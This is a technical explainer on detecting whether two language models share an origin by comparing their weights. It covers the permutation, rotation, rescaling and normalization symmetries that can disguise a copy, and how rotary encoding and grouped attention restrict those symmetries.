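# Comparing neural network weights when permutations, rotations and rescaling may hide a shared origin

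## What two sets of weights can show about a shared origin

A language model is a neural network, and its developer stores or publishes it mostly as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until the network predicts text well. Anyone who has the finished weights can train them further for a new purpose (fine-tuning), shrink the model, or blend it with others, then release the result under a new name. Comparing two models' weights is one way to find out whether this has happened.

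A cryptographic hash (a short checksum of the file) can identify an exact copy of a model's weights. But a hash fails after any change to the weights, as *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out, and further training changes nearly all of them slightly. The owner of a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, can also reorder, rotate or rescale many of its weights without affecting what the model computes. After such a change, a direct copy can look unrelated to its source.

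Several groups want to know whether two models share an origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) mentions independent auditors who trace open-weight models, and developers who want to protect their work and enforce their licences. Regulators have an interest too. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects the tracing of rebranded models with regulatory requirements for a transparent chain of custody. Much of the demand is for basic record-keeping. Hugging Face, which had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, has an optional, unverified field for a model's parent. More than 60% of the models document no parent, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which presents a tool for checking declared lineage and treats a false accusation, rather than a missed copy, as the worst error such a tool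 can make.

The examiner needs the weights of both models, so an outsider cannot make this comparison when a company offers a model only through an online interface, though they can still study its answers. The developer does not need to have prepared anything. A fingerprint, as Liu and colleagues use the term, comes from characteristics the model already has, unlike a watermark, which is a signal someone plants in a model on purpose.

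### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its embedding matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and each row is a vector of d numbers. The model first looks up the row for each input token. In Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta that much of this research uses as a test case, d is 4,096.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 2 7B. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. Since every layer reads from the same stream and adds to it, the layers share one coordinate system, and changing the stream's coordinates in only one layer would break the rest.

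Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, using several heads in parallel. For a stream vector x, a head computes a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the keys at others and divides each result by the square root of the key's width. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which the head uses to take a weighted average of the values. An output matrix W_O maps this average back to the width of the stream.

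The other block is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Most current language models use a gated version, which Zhu and colleagues write as

D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)).

Here G (gate) and U (up) are matrices with h rows and d columns, D (down) has d rows and h columns, σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A hidden neuron is one row of G, the matching row of U and the matching column of D. Each layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden neurons. The formula adds up their contributions, so their order does not affect the result.

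Normalization layers between the blocks control the stream's scale. The common type, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its overall size and then multiplies each channel by a learned number, its gain. Because a weight matrix comes next, we can multiply the gains into that matrix and set them to one. This step, called gain folding, changes the stored gains and matrix but not the output. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses it in a method for compressing models. After the last layer, a final matrix (the head, or unembedding) converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token, from which the model picks the next token.

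### What counts as a shared origin

Research on weight comparison defines whether two models are related by their initial weights, rather than by their training data, answers or staff. Zhu and colleagues treat only the initial weights as random. They treat everything afterwards, including the choice of data, its order and any randomness during training, as part of a fixed procedure that turns initial weights into final ones. Two models are then independent if their initial weights were independent. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) similarly counts models as related if they began from the same initialization and unrelated if they did not, however much training data they share.

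Two models share an origin if their weights derive, through any amount of training, from the same initial or trained weights. A fine-tune therefore shares an origin with its base model and with any other fine-tune of that base. Zhang and Goldstein also include continued pretraining (sometimes on trillions more tokens), pruning (deleting neurons or channels), and upcycling (starting a larger model from the weights of a smaller one).

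If two teams start from the same random seed and then train on different data, their models have a shared origin even though neither team took anything the other had trained. A shared origin is therefore a weaker finding than copying. The relation is also symmetric, because its definition doesn't distinguish parent from child. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats the direction of descent as a separate problem, to be solved after a family of related models is known, and uses a third model from the family to infer it.

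Training on the same data could in principle push two unrelated models toward the same weights, which would make the definition hard to apply. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained two models of the same 7-billion-parameter design (OLMo) on the same dataset, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points between 100 million and 18 billion tokens, and their statistical tests gave results distributed as expected for unrelated models. Eighteen billion tokens is a short run by current standards, so the experiment covers early training better than late training.

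In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". A student that starts from fresh random weights has no shared origin with its teacher, even though it learned from the teacher's outputs. Thakur and Khoury tested this on small language models of about 30 million parameters. Their similarity score, which is close to 1 for near-identical weights, averaged 0.002 for distilled students and 0.003 for independently trained models. The lowest score for a true descendant was 0.855, and pruning had removed 70% of that model's weights. The students did agree with their teachers' predictions more often than before distillation, but comparing weights won't help a licence holder show that a model was distilled from theirs.

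Models that share an origin can also behave differently. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's next-token predictions are closer to those of Amber, a model trained independently, than to those of Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2.

### Cosine similarity and the swapped neurons

The simplest way to compare two models of the same shape is to write each one's weights as one long vector and measure the angle between the two vectors. The cosine of this angle, called the cosine similarity, is the vectors' dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96.

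Comparing the directions of two weight vectors works very well on ordinary copies. *HuRef*, an early fingerprinting method for language models, relies on the observation that the direction of the weight vector hardly changes once pretraining has converged, even through continued pretraining and fine-tuning. Bin Adil and Aamir found a similarity of 0.998 between the open model Mistral 7B and a quantized copy (stored at lower numerical precision), compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Unrelated pairs do not always score so close to zero. Thakur and Khoury report 0.158 for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, so an examiner has to measure the background level rather than assume it.

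The method can fail even on a network with only two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. The output is the sum of the two products.

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 3 |
| B | −1, 2 | −1 |

For the input (1, 2), neuron A computes 2·1 + 1·2 = 4 and neuron B computes −1·1 + 2·2 = 3, so the output is 3·4 − 1·3 = 9. If we list B before A and move each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the output is −1·3 + 3·4, which is still 9. The two networks give the same output for every input because the swap only changes the order in which the terms are added.

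The stored weights of the two networks differ. Listing the incoming weights and then the outgoing weights gives the vector (2, 1, −1, 2, 3, −1) for the original network and (−1, 2, 2, 1, −1, 3) for the swapped one. Their dot product is −6 and each has squared length 20, so their cosine similarity is −6/20 = −0.3. An unaltered copy would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the original.

This swap is a symmetry, a change that can be made to essentially any weights of an architecture and leaves the output exactly the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the many kinds that different network components allow. The swap is a permutation, which reorders interchangeable parts. A layer with n hidden neurons has n! orderings, and for the 11,008 neurons in one layer of Llama 2 7B that number has nearly forty thousand digits.

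Thakur and Khoury took public fine-tunes of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, shuffled the hidden neurons in their MLP layers, and compared each fine-tune with its base model before and after the shuffle. The shuffled models still computed the same function, but their cosine similarity to the base fell by between 0.934 and 0.993. Since the maximum score is 1, this left it close to zero.

### Orthogonal matrices and singular values

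Permutation matrices belong to a larger class, the orthogonal matrices. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. For example, the orthogonal matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) sends the vector (5, 0) to (3, 4), and both have length 5. Orthogonal matrices preserve length because the squared length of Qx is xᵀQᵀQx = xᵀx, and they preserve angles by the same argument. The permutation matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which exchanges the two entries of a vector, is a reflection, but the literature often uses "rotation" for every orthogonal matrix, as *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) does explicitly.

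Rotations can hide a shared origin because the coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Ashkboos and colleagues prove that if a transformer uses RMSNorm and its gains are folded into the neighboring matrices, one can rotate the stream and adjust those matrices so that the output stays the same. Such a rotation can mix all 4,096 channels of a model like Llama 2 7B, and reordering the channels cannot undo the mixing.

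Rotating a matrix doesn't change its singular values, though. Any matrix acts as a rotation, followed by a stretch along perpendicular axes, followed by another rotation, and the singular values are the stretch factors. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 1, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Multiplying it on the left by the rotation above gives rows (1.8, −0.8) and (2.4, 0.6). Every entry has changed, and the cosine similarity between the two flattened matrices is only 0.6, but the new matrix still turns the circle into an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 1, now tilted.

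### Three remedies

An examiner who suspects such changes can measure invariants, align the two models, or put each model into a canonical form.

An invariant is a quantity that a given symmetry leaves unchanged. A matrix's singular values are invariant under rotation and permutation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, summarize only the shape of the singular values' distribution, which also stays the same when the whole matrix is multiplied by a constant. Products of matrices can also be invariants. In the two-neuron network, multiplying the outgoing weights (3, −1) by the matrix of incoming weights gives (7, 1). The swapped network gives the same result, because the product sums over the neurons and their order doesn't affect the sum. Thakur and Khoury built their score on products of this kind, and shuffling neurons in the public models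 changed the score by less than one part in ten million.

Comparing invariants takes little compute because it requires no search, but invariants discard information. Many different matrices have singular values 3 and 1, and every orthogonal matrix has singular values all equal to 1. In Thakur and Khoury's comparison on small language models, a distance based on singular values ranked a related pair above an unrelated one only about 73% of the time, while their product-based score did so every time. An invariant is unaffected only by particular changes, however, and a rotation of the residual stream does change the product-based score.

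Alignment instead tries to reverse the change. The examiner looks for the permutation, rotation or rescaling that brings one model's weights closest to the other's, then compares them. Two neurons can be ordered in two ways, which give cosine similarities of −0.3 and 1, and the similarity of 1 reveals the copy. For thousands of neurons, the examiner uses an algorithm for linear assignment, which pairs the items in two lists one to one to maximize total similarity. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed such methods in *Git Re-Basin* for a different purpose, merging separately trained networks.

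Reordering the neurons of one image classifier has made it possible to move in a straight line from its weights to those of another, independently trained classifier without the error rising. Alignment picks the best match available, so it raises the similarity of unrelated models as well as related ones. A high score after alignment is therefore weak evidence of a shared origin unless we know how high unrelated models score after the same treatment.

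A canonical form is one standard representative for all the weight settings that symmetries connect. For the two-neuron network, the rule might be to list the neuron with the larger outgoing weight first, which puts A before B whatever their order in the file. The form also needs a rule for scale, because doubling A's incoming weights to (4, 2) and halving its outgoing weight to 1.5 leaves the output the same. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) rescales each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and multiplies its outgoing weights by the original length. Both versions of A then have the same incoming weights and an outgoing weight of about 6.71.

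An examiner with a large library of models can standardize each one once instead of aligning every pair. The weak point is putting the neurons in a standard order. The procedure in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* removes scaling exactly but permutations only approximately, because it orders neurons by aligning every network to a common reference, and the available alignment methods are approximate. Sorting neurons by the size of their outgoing weights avoids the reference model, but a little fine-tuning can reverse the order of two neurons whose weights are nearly equal in size. The standard forms of the model and its descendant then differ at both positions.

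## List the changes that leave a transformer's output the same

A change to a transformer's weights leaves the output the same when one matrix makes the change and the next matrix undoes it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) sorts these changes by what lies between the two matrices, which determines what the second can undo. It can undo a reordering if the function between them acts on each number separately, as the nonlinearity in an MLP does. It can undo any rotation if RMSNorm lies between them, and any invertible matrix if nothing nonlinear does.

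The derivations below assume a plain transformer, with an RMSNorm before each block and before the output matrix, no bias terms, and no rotary position encoding. Most current models do use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. In those models, some of the changes to queries and keys no longer leave the output the same.

### Reordering neurons and heads

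Let P be a permutation matrix. To reorder the neurons of the MLP D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)), replace G with PG, U with PU and D with DPᵀ. Since σ and ⊙ work entry by entry, P moves to the front and cancels:

DPᵀ(σ(PGx) ⊙ (PUx)) = DPᵀP(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)).

The three matrices have to change together. If someone reorders G but not U, each gate multiplies the wrong neuron's value and the model stops working.

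One can also rescale a gated MLP without changing its output, by multiplying a row of U by any nonzero number and dividing the matching column of D by the same number (Li and Shen, 2026, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*). The two factors cancel because no nonlinearity acts on Ux alone.

Attention heads can change places for the same reason as neurons. The output matrix W_O consists of one block of columns per head, and the attention block adds up the heads' contributions, so moving a head's query, key, value and output weights to another slot only reorders the sum. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each layer, which can be ordered in 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) ways. In some larger models, including Llama 2 70B, groups of query heads share one key and value head, so a query head has to stay with its group.

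### Changing the basis inside a head

Take two positions in the text with normalized stream vectors x and y. The attention score between them, before division by a constant, is the dot product of a query and a key:

(W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀW_QᵀW_K y.

An attention head's scores depend on its query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, only through the product W_QᵀW_K. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with M⁻ᵀW_K, where M⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of M, leaves the output the same because the new product, W_QᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀW_K, equals W_QᵀW_K.

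For example, let M have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that M⁻ᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The query (2, 1) and the key (3, 5) have a dot product of 11. M turns the query into (3, 1), and M⁻ᵀ turns the key into (3, 2). Their dot product is still 9 + 2 = 11, although both vectors have changed length.

The value and output matrices can also be changed together without affecting the output. A head computes W_O(a₁W_V x₁ + a₂W_V x₂ + …), where the attention weights a₁, a₂, … are single numbers. Replacing W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_OB⁻¹, for any invertible matrix B, leaves the result unchanged because B⁻¹B cancels in every term.

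These changes include more than rotations, which affects what an examiner can measure. M can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it can change the singular values of W_Q, but the product W_QᵀW_K stays exactly the same.

*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023) lists the query-key change along with permutations and rescalings, and uses them to watermark models. Such changes seem to be rare in practice. Zhang and Goldstein find that in almost all real cases, the transformations inside attention layers are the identity, meaning no change at all. This includes every model in LeaFBench, a benchmark for model fingerprinting.

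### Folding the gains

Folding a normalization layer's gains into the next weight matrix W leaves the output the same because W(Γn) = (WΓ)n, where n is the normalized vector and Γ is the diagonal matrix of the gains.

Every matrix that takes a normalization layer's output as input has to absorb that layer's gains. These matrices are W_Q, W_K and W_V for the normalization before attention, G and U for the one before the MLP, and the output matrix for the one at the end of the model. Some models use a single matrix for both the embeddings and the output. Folding the final gains into the output matrix makes the two different, so the folded model has to store them separately.

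Folding also works in reverse, since doubling one channel's gain and halving the matching column of each matrix that takes that channel as input leaves the output unchanged. Two files can therefore hold different gains and matrices for the same model, so it makes sense to fold the gains in both before comparing anything else.

### Why RMSNorm allows rotations and nothing more

Write n(x) for x divided by its root mean square, with no gains. The root mean square of a vector is its length divided by √d. An orthogonal matrix Q preserves length, so x and Qx have the same root mean square r, and

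n(Qx) = Qx/r = Q n(x).

Rotating and then normalizing gives the same vector as normalizing and then rotating. In mathematical terms, the two operations commute.

Only orthogonal matrices commute with RMSNorm. Suppose an invertible matrix A satisfies n(Ax) = A n(x) for every nonzero x. The left side is Ax divided by the root mean square of Ax, and the right side is Ax divided by the root mean square of x. The two root mean squares must be equal, so A preserves the length of every vector. Then xᵀAᵀAx = xᵀx for all x. Since AᵀA is symmetric, this implies AᵀA = I, so A is orthogonal.

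The next matrix cannot always correct for a stretch applied before normalization. Suppose someone doubles the first of two channels. The vector (5, 0) becomes (10, 0), and (0, 5) stays the same. Normalization brings both to their usual size, so they need no correction. But (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), which points in a new direction, and normalization does not undo that. No single correction to the next matrix works for all three vectors.

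*DotResize* (2025) makes models narrower by merging neurons. It starts from a general invertible matrix, then uses a QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into an orthogonal and a triangular factor, to stay within the limit set by RMSNorm.

Besides rotations, Li and Shen allow multiplying the whole stream by a positive number, because RMSNorm removes any overall scale. Most implementations add a tiny constant inside the normalization to avoid dividing by zero. This constant doesn't affect rotations, but rescaling preserves the output only approximately unless someone adjusts the constant too.

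### Following one rotation through the model

Fold all the gains and choose one orthogonal matrix Q of width d. Each weight matrix then changes according to how it touches the residual stream:

- Each embedding vector e becomes Qe.
- Each matrix W that reads from the stream (W_Q, W_K, W_V, G, U and the output matrix) becomes WQᵀ.
- Each matrix W that writes to the stream (W_O and D) becomes QW.

The stream now starts at Qe instead of e. When a block receives Qx instead of x, its normalization produces Q n(x). The new query matrix, W_Q Qᵀ, turns this into W_Q Qᵀ Q n(x) = W_Q n(x), which is the original query. The same cancellation gives the original keys, values and MLP activations. Where the original block added u, the new one adds Qu, so the stream becomes Qx + Qu = Q(x + u).

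The next block therefore receives the original stream rotated by the same Q, and the same argument applies at every layer. The output matrix F has become FQᵀ, and FQᵀQ n(x) = F n(x), so the model assigns every token its original score. *SliceGPT*, by Ashkboos and colleagues, gives essentially this proof.

The layers must all use the same Q because they share the stream's coordinates. So Zhang and Goldstein separate one "outer" transformation, shared by every layer, from "inner" ones that can differ between layers. An examiner can therefore look for the shared rotation in one pair of matrices, such as the embeddings, and test it on all the others.

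### Why the gains have to be folded first

If the gains Γ stay in the normalization layer, a reading matrix receives ΓQ n(x), and multiplying by Qᵀ no longer cancels Q because Γ is between them. To cancel Q, the layer would have to apply QΓQᵀ instead of Γ. The layer stores only one number per channel, so QΓQᵀ would have to be diagonal.

QΓQᵀ is usually not diagonal. With gains of 2 and 1 and a rotation by 45 degrees, it has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). The entries of 0.5 mix the two channels, and the normalization layer can't store them because it has only one gain per channel. After the gains are folded into the weights of the next linear layer, Γ is the identity and QIQᵀ = I, so the rotation no longer mixes channels inside the normalization layer.

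Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works out which changes still preserve the output when the gains are not folded. If no two channels have the same gains in every normalization layer, the only orthogonal changes left are signed permutations, which reorder the channels and can flip the sign of any of them. In the five public models Sweeney checked, no two channels had the same gains in every normalization layer, although in some individual layers hundreds of channels shared a gain with another channel.

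At a width of 4,096 there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ × 4096! signed permutations, a number with more than 14,000 digits. An examiner who searches only for reorderings will miss the sign flips. In Sweeney's tests on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, a matching method that ignored signs recovered about half of the channels, while one that accounted for signs recovered every channel.

A rotated model can also have ordinary, unequal gains because folding is reversible, so finding them in a file does not rule out a full rotation.

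### Rotations in compressed models

Engineers mostly use these rotations to reduce the memory and compute that models need. Ashkboos and colleagues introduced the residual-stream rotation in *SliceGPT* to delete channels. They run sample text through the model and find the directions in which the stream varies most (its principal components). They then rotate the stream so that each direction becomes a channel, and delete the channels with the least variation.

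The rotation does not affect the output, but deleting a quarter of the channels raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B on a standard text collection from 5.47 to 7.24. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Without the rotation, deleting only a few of the rows or columns with the smallest weights raised perplexity into the thousands.

The best rotation turned out to differ from block to block, so SliceGPT adds a matrix to the skip connection around each block to convert that block's coordinates into the next block's. A plain transformer has no such matrices, so finding them in a file is a sign that SliceGPT was used.

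*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) used the rotation for quantization. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If one channel carries much larger numbers than the rest, the 16 values must cover a wide range, and the small numbers round to zero. A rotation can spread the large number across many channels. For example, a suitable rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but half the maximum.

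QuaRot uses randomized Hadamard matrices, which are orthogonal matrices whose entries differ only in sign. Its 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B reached a perplexity of 6.10, against 5.47 for the 16-bit original. SmoothQuant, an earlier 4-bit method without rotations, reached 83.12. Rotating the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took five minutes on a single GPU, and quantizing it then took two hours.

Besides the residual stream, QuaRot rotates the value-output basis in each head and the inputs to the MLP's D matrix. The MLP's nonlinearity prevents earlier weights from absorbing the rotation of D's inputs, so the program applies it each time the model runs, and D absorbs its inverse. Someone who compares only the stored D matrices will therefore find a difference that this rotation cancels when the model runs.

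Later methods learn the rotation instead of drawing it at random. *DFRot* (2024) lists SpinQuant and OSTQuant among them. GaugeQuant (Bento and Seabra, *Gauge Quant*, 2026) learns rotations while the model is still training. It adds a penalty for large activations, which adjusts only the rotations and doesn't affect how the weights learn to predict text. GaugeQuant rotates the value-output basis and the MLP's hidden activations, but not the residual stream. The value-output rotation is merged into the stored weights, while the MLP rotation again needs an extra step at run time.

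With 4-bit weights, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 5.45 using GaugeQuant and 13.22 using the same extra training without a learned rotation. The test used a single passage of 2,048 tokens, and in a separate test that also used 4-bit activations, accuracy on reasoning tasks did not improve. The result is only preliminary evidence for the method, but it shows that training can directly produce rotated weights.

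Theus and colleagues also use these symmetries to merge separately trained models, and *ARO* (2026) uses them to design training algorithms. A developer may therefore publish rotated weights for ordinary engineering reasons. If one model is a rotated copy of another, that is evidence of a shared origin, but the rotation alone is weak evidence that anyone meant to hide it.

### Counting the freedom

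A rotation of a d-dimensional space has d(d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, one for each pair of channels, because the space can turn in the plane spanned by any two channels. Bento and Seabra build their rotations from matrices with A = −Aᵀ, which have the same number of free entries because the diagonal is zero and the entries below it are the negatives of those above. A width of 4,096 gives 4096 × 4095 / 2 = 8,386,560 degrees of freedom.

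The table gives the same kind of count for a plain transformer with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B: 32 layers, 32 heads of width 128 per layer, and 11,008 neurons per MLP. Llama 2 itself uses rotary encoding, which removes most of the freedom to change the query and key weights without changing the output.

| Change | Available choices |
|---|---|
| Order of MLP neurons | 11,008! orderings in each layer |
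| Order of attention heads | 32! orderings in each layer |
| Query-key and value-output bases | 2 × 128² dimensions per head, 33,554,432 in total |
| Scale between U and D | 11,008 dimensions per layer, 352,256 in total |
| Gains | 4,096 dimensions in each of 65 normalization layers, 266,240 in total |
| Rotation of the residual stream | 8,386,560 dimensions, shared by all layers |

Each MLP layer can have its own neuron ordering. Across all 32 layers, the number of possible orderings has about 1.27 million digits, so nobody can find the right one by trying them one by one.

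The continuous changes add up to about 43 million dimensions. That is a large space to search, but it is only about 0.6% of the model's roughly 6.7 billion dimensions, one for each weight. The changes preserve the rest of the information in the weights, which is why invariants and alignment can work.

### What rounding does

The equations above hold in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore say that QuaRot's rotation leaves the output unchanged "assuming sufficient precision".

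Permutations cause very little rounding error, because they move the stored numbers without altering them and change only the order in which the computer adds them. Sweeney randomly reordered the channels of seven models in 32-bit arithmetic, and flipped signs where the architecture allowed it. The largest change in any output score was 0.000128. Flipping signs in GPT-2, whose type of normalization does not allow it, changed scores by as much as 105.8, so a real symmetry is easy to tell from a faulty one despite rounding.

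Rotation replaces each weight with a sum of up to 4,096 products, which the computer has to round before storing. Of the two common 16-bit formats, float16 rounds a typical number by up to about 0.05% and bfloat16 by up to about 0.4%. A rotated model in 16-bit arithmetic therefore matches its source only approximately. Developers limit the error by computing the rotated weights at higher precision and rounding once at the end. Bento and Seabra did this in 32-bit arithmetic, and in their 16-bit check Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 4.08 both with and without the learned rotations.

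Low precision can do more harm when it is used to compute the rotation itself. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos and colleagues calculated the principal components in both 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. For Llama 2 70B with a quarter of its channels removed, perplexity was 4.89 with the 64-bit calculation and 7.01 with the 32-bit one.

If two tokens have almost the same score, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. To check whether two files compute the same function, an examiner should therefore compare the models' output scores on fixed inputs, allowing a small tolerance, rather than their generated text.

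## Remove the changes that rotary encoding, LayerNorm and gating rule out

Real models differ from the plain transformer above, and some of the differences remove symmetries. An examiner should know which symmetries remain before trying to align two models, because every extra change that an alignment method can try raises the best score that unrelated models can reach.

### How rotary encoding blocks a change of basis

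Attention on its own ignores word order, so a transformer needs a signal of position. The original transformer added a fixed vector of sines and cosines to each embedding. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this leaves the symmetries of attention unchanged because it only shifts the input.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) acts inside the heads. It splits the 128 channels of a query or key into 64 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position m, it rotates pair i by the angle mφᵢ, where φᵢ is a fixed speed. The first pair rotates by one radian per position, and each later pair rotates more slowly than the one before.

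Write R_m for the whole rotation at position m. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the score (again leaving out the constant divisor) is

(R_m W_Q x)ᵀ(R_n W_K y) = xᵀW_QᵀR_{n−m}W_K y.

Replacing W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with M⁻ᵀW_K, as before, turns the middle of the formula into W_QᵀMᵀR_{n−m}M⁻ᵀW_K. In a plain transformer Mᵀ and M⁻ᵀ are next to each other and cancel, but here the rotation R_{n−m} separates them, so they cancel only if M commutes with it. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, notes that one could correct for the rotation at any single distance n − m, but the stored weights have to work at every distance.

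In the earlier example, the query (2, 1) and the key (3, 5) had a dot product of 11, and a change of basis turned them into (3, 1) and (3, 2), which also gives 11. Suppose the two tokens are far enough apart that RoPE rotates the key by a quarter turn relative to the query. The original key becomes (−5, 3) and the score is −7. The changed key becomes (−2, 3) and the score is −3, so the change of basis alters what the model computes.

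### One complex number per pair

Since R_k is R_1 applied k times, M commutes with every rotation if it commutes with R_1. Divide M into two-by-two blocks, and let B be the block that carries pair j into pair i. Commuting requires

R(φᵢ)B = B R(φⱼ),

where R(φ) is a plane rotation by φ. If i and j are different pairs, they turn at different speeds. The two rotations then have no eigenvalue in common, which forces B to be zero. M therefore cannot mix two pairs, or even swap them.

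If i and j are the same pair, B must commute with a single plane rotation. If B has rows (a, c) and (b, d), multiplying in both orders and comparing entries gives c = −b and d = a, so B has rows (a, −b) and (b, a). If we read the pair as a complex number, B multiplies it by a + bi, which rotates it and scales its length. The matching change to the keys, M⁻ᵀ, rotates the pair by the same angle and divides its length by the same factor.

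For example, multiplying by 2i doubles a query's length and rotates it by a quarter turn, so (2, 1) becomes (−2, 4). The key (3, 5) is rotated the same way but halved in length, so it becomes (−2.5, 1.5). Their dot product is 5 + 6 = 11, the same as in the original model. If RoPE rotates the key by another quarter turn, the score is 3 − 10 = −7, which also matches the original.

The remaining freedom is one non-zero complex number per pair. Tran and colleagues derive this and prove that, for almost all weights, a head has no other query-key symmetry. A head of width 128 has 64 pairs, and a complex number has two real dimensions, so the head keeps 128 of 128² = 16,384 dimensions of query-key freedom, less than 1%. Only 64 of the 128 are angles, which Bento and Seabra judged too few to reduce large activations by much, so GaugeQuant does not change the queries and keys.

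RoPE doesn't restrict the value-output freedom, because it doesn't act on the values. Any invertible matrix B can still be inserted between W_V and W_O, with its inverse, which gives 16,384 dimensions per head. The residual stream can also still be rotated, since that rotation acts on the input side of W_Q and W_K and RoPE acts on their output. For Llama 2 7B, the query-key total falls from 16,777,216 dimensions to 131,072, and the total for all continuous changes from about 43 million to about 26 million.

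The order of a model's query and key rows can also depend on the file format. Meta's original Llama code pairs neighboring channels, while Hugging Face's version pairs channel 1 with channel 65, channel 2 with channel 66, and so on. An examiner therefore has to convert one format to the other before comparing the rows.

In models with key biases, RoPE also removes the freedom to change those biases. Without RoPE, a key bias adds the same amount to a query's score with every key, and softmax ignores a constant added to all scores. Morrow shows that the key bias then has no effect on the output, so it can take any value. With RoPE, the amount depends on the distance to each key and no longer cancels. A change of basis must also multiply the query bias by M and the key bias by M⁻ᵀ.

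### Heads that share keys and values

Models like Llama 2 70B use grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head. This saves memory when the model runs. Llama 2 70B has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so each group has 8 query heads.

Each query head has to stay with its group, but one can still reorder whole groups and reorder the query heads within a group. This gives 8! × (8!)⁸, or about 2.8 × 10⁴¹, orderings per layer, compared with about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ for 64 independent heads. Each group can have its own internal order, although Zhang and Goldstein write their list of changes with one internal order for all the groups in a layer.

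Sharing also means that if a key head's basis is changed by multiplying it by M⁻ᵀ, all 8 query heads that use it need the same M. Morrow therefore counts the query-key freedom per group instead of per head. Without RoPE, this would reduce the freedom from 1,048,576 to 131,072 dimensions per layer in a model shaped like Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B uses RoPE, which leaves 8 × 128 = 1,024. Likewise, each value head has one matrix B, and the output weights of every query head in its group have to absorb B⁻¹.

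One of the remaining changes multiplies all the queries in a group by a number c and divides the shared keys by c. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, uses this kind of rescaling to show that gradient size is a poor guide to which heads matter. Kim also measured the imbalance between such paired matrices in eight public models and found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance them. A large imbalance would therefore be unusual, but it would still be weak evidence of an attempt to hide a copy, because some quantization tools also move scale from one matrix to another.

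### Query-key normalization and sign flips

Some newer models, including Qwen3, apply an RMSNorm to each head's query and key just before RoPE, so their lengths no longer matter. Multiplying a head's W_Q or W_K by any positive number, without adjusting the other, therefore leaves the head's output unchanged, apart from the effect of the tiny constant inside the normalization.

In other respects, normalization leaves less freedom. Stretching one pair of channels more than the others changes the query's direction, which normalization doesn't correct, so W_Q and W_K can no longer have a separate stretch factor for each pair. Rotating a pair doesn't affect the division by length, but the learned gains come next, and a rotation doesn't commute with two unequal gains. We can't fold these gains into a later weight matrix because the next step is RoPE, which has no weights.

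Sign flips do commute with the gains. Zhang and Goldstein allow any pattern of plus and minus signs on the channels of a head, provided that the queries and keys get the same pattern. This allows too many patterns, because some do not commute with RoPE. For example, a quarter turn takes the point (1, 0) to (0, 1), and flipping the second sign then gives (0, −1). Flipping the second sign first leaves (1, 0) unchanged, and the turn then gives (0, 1).

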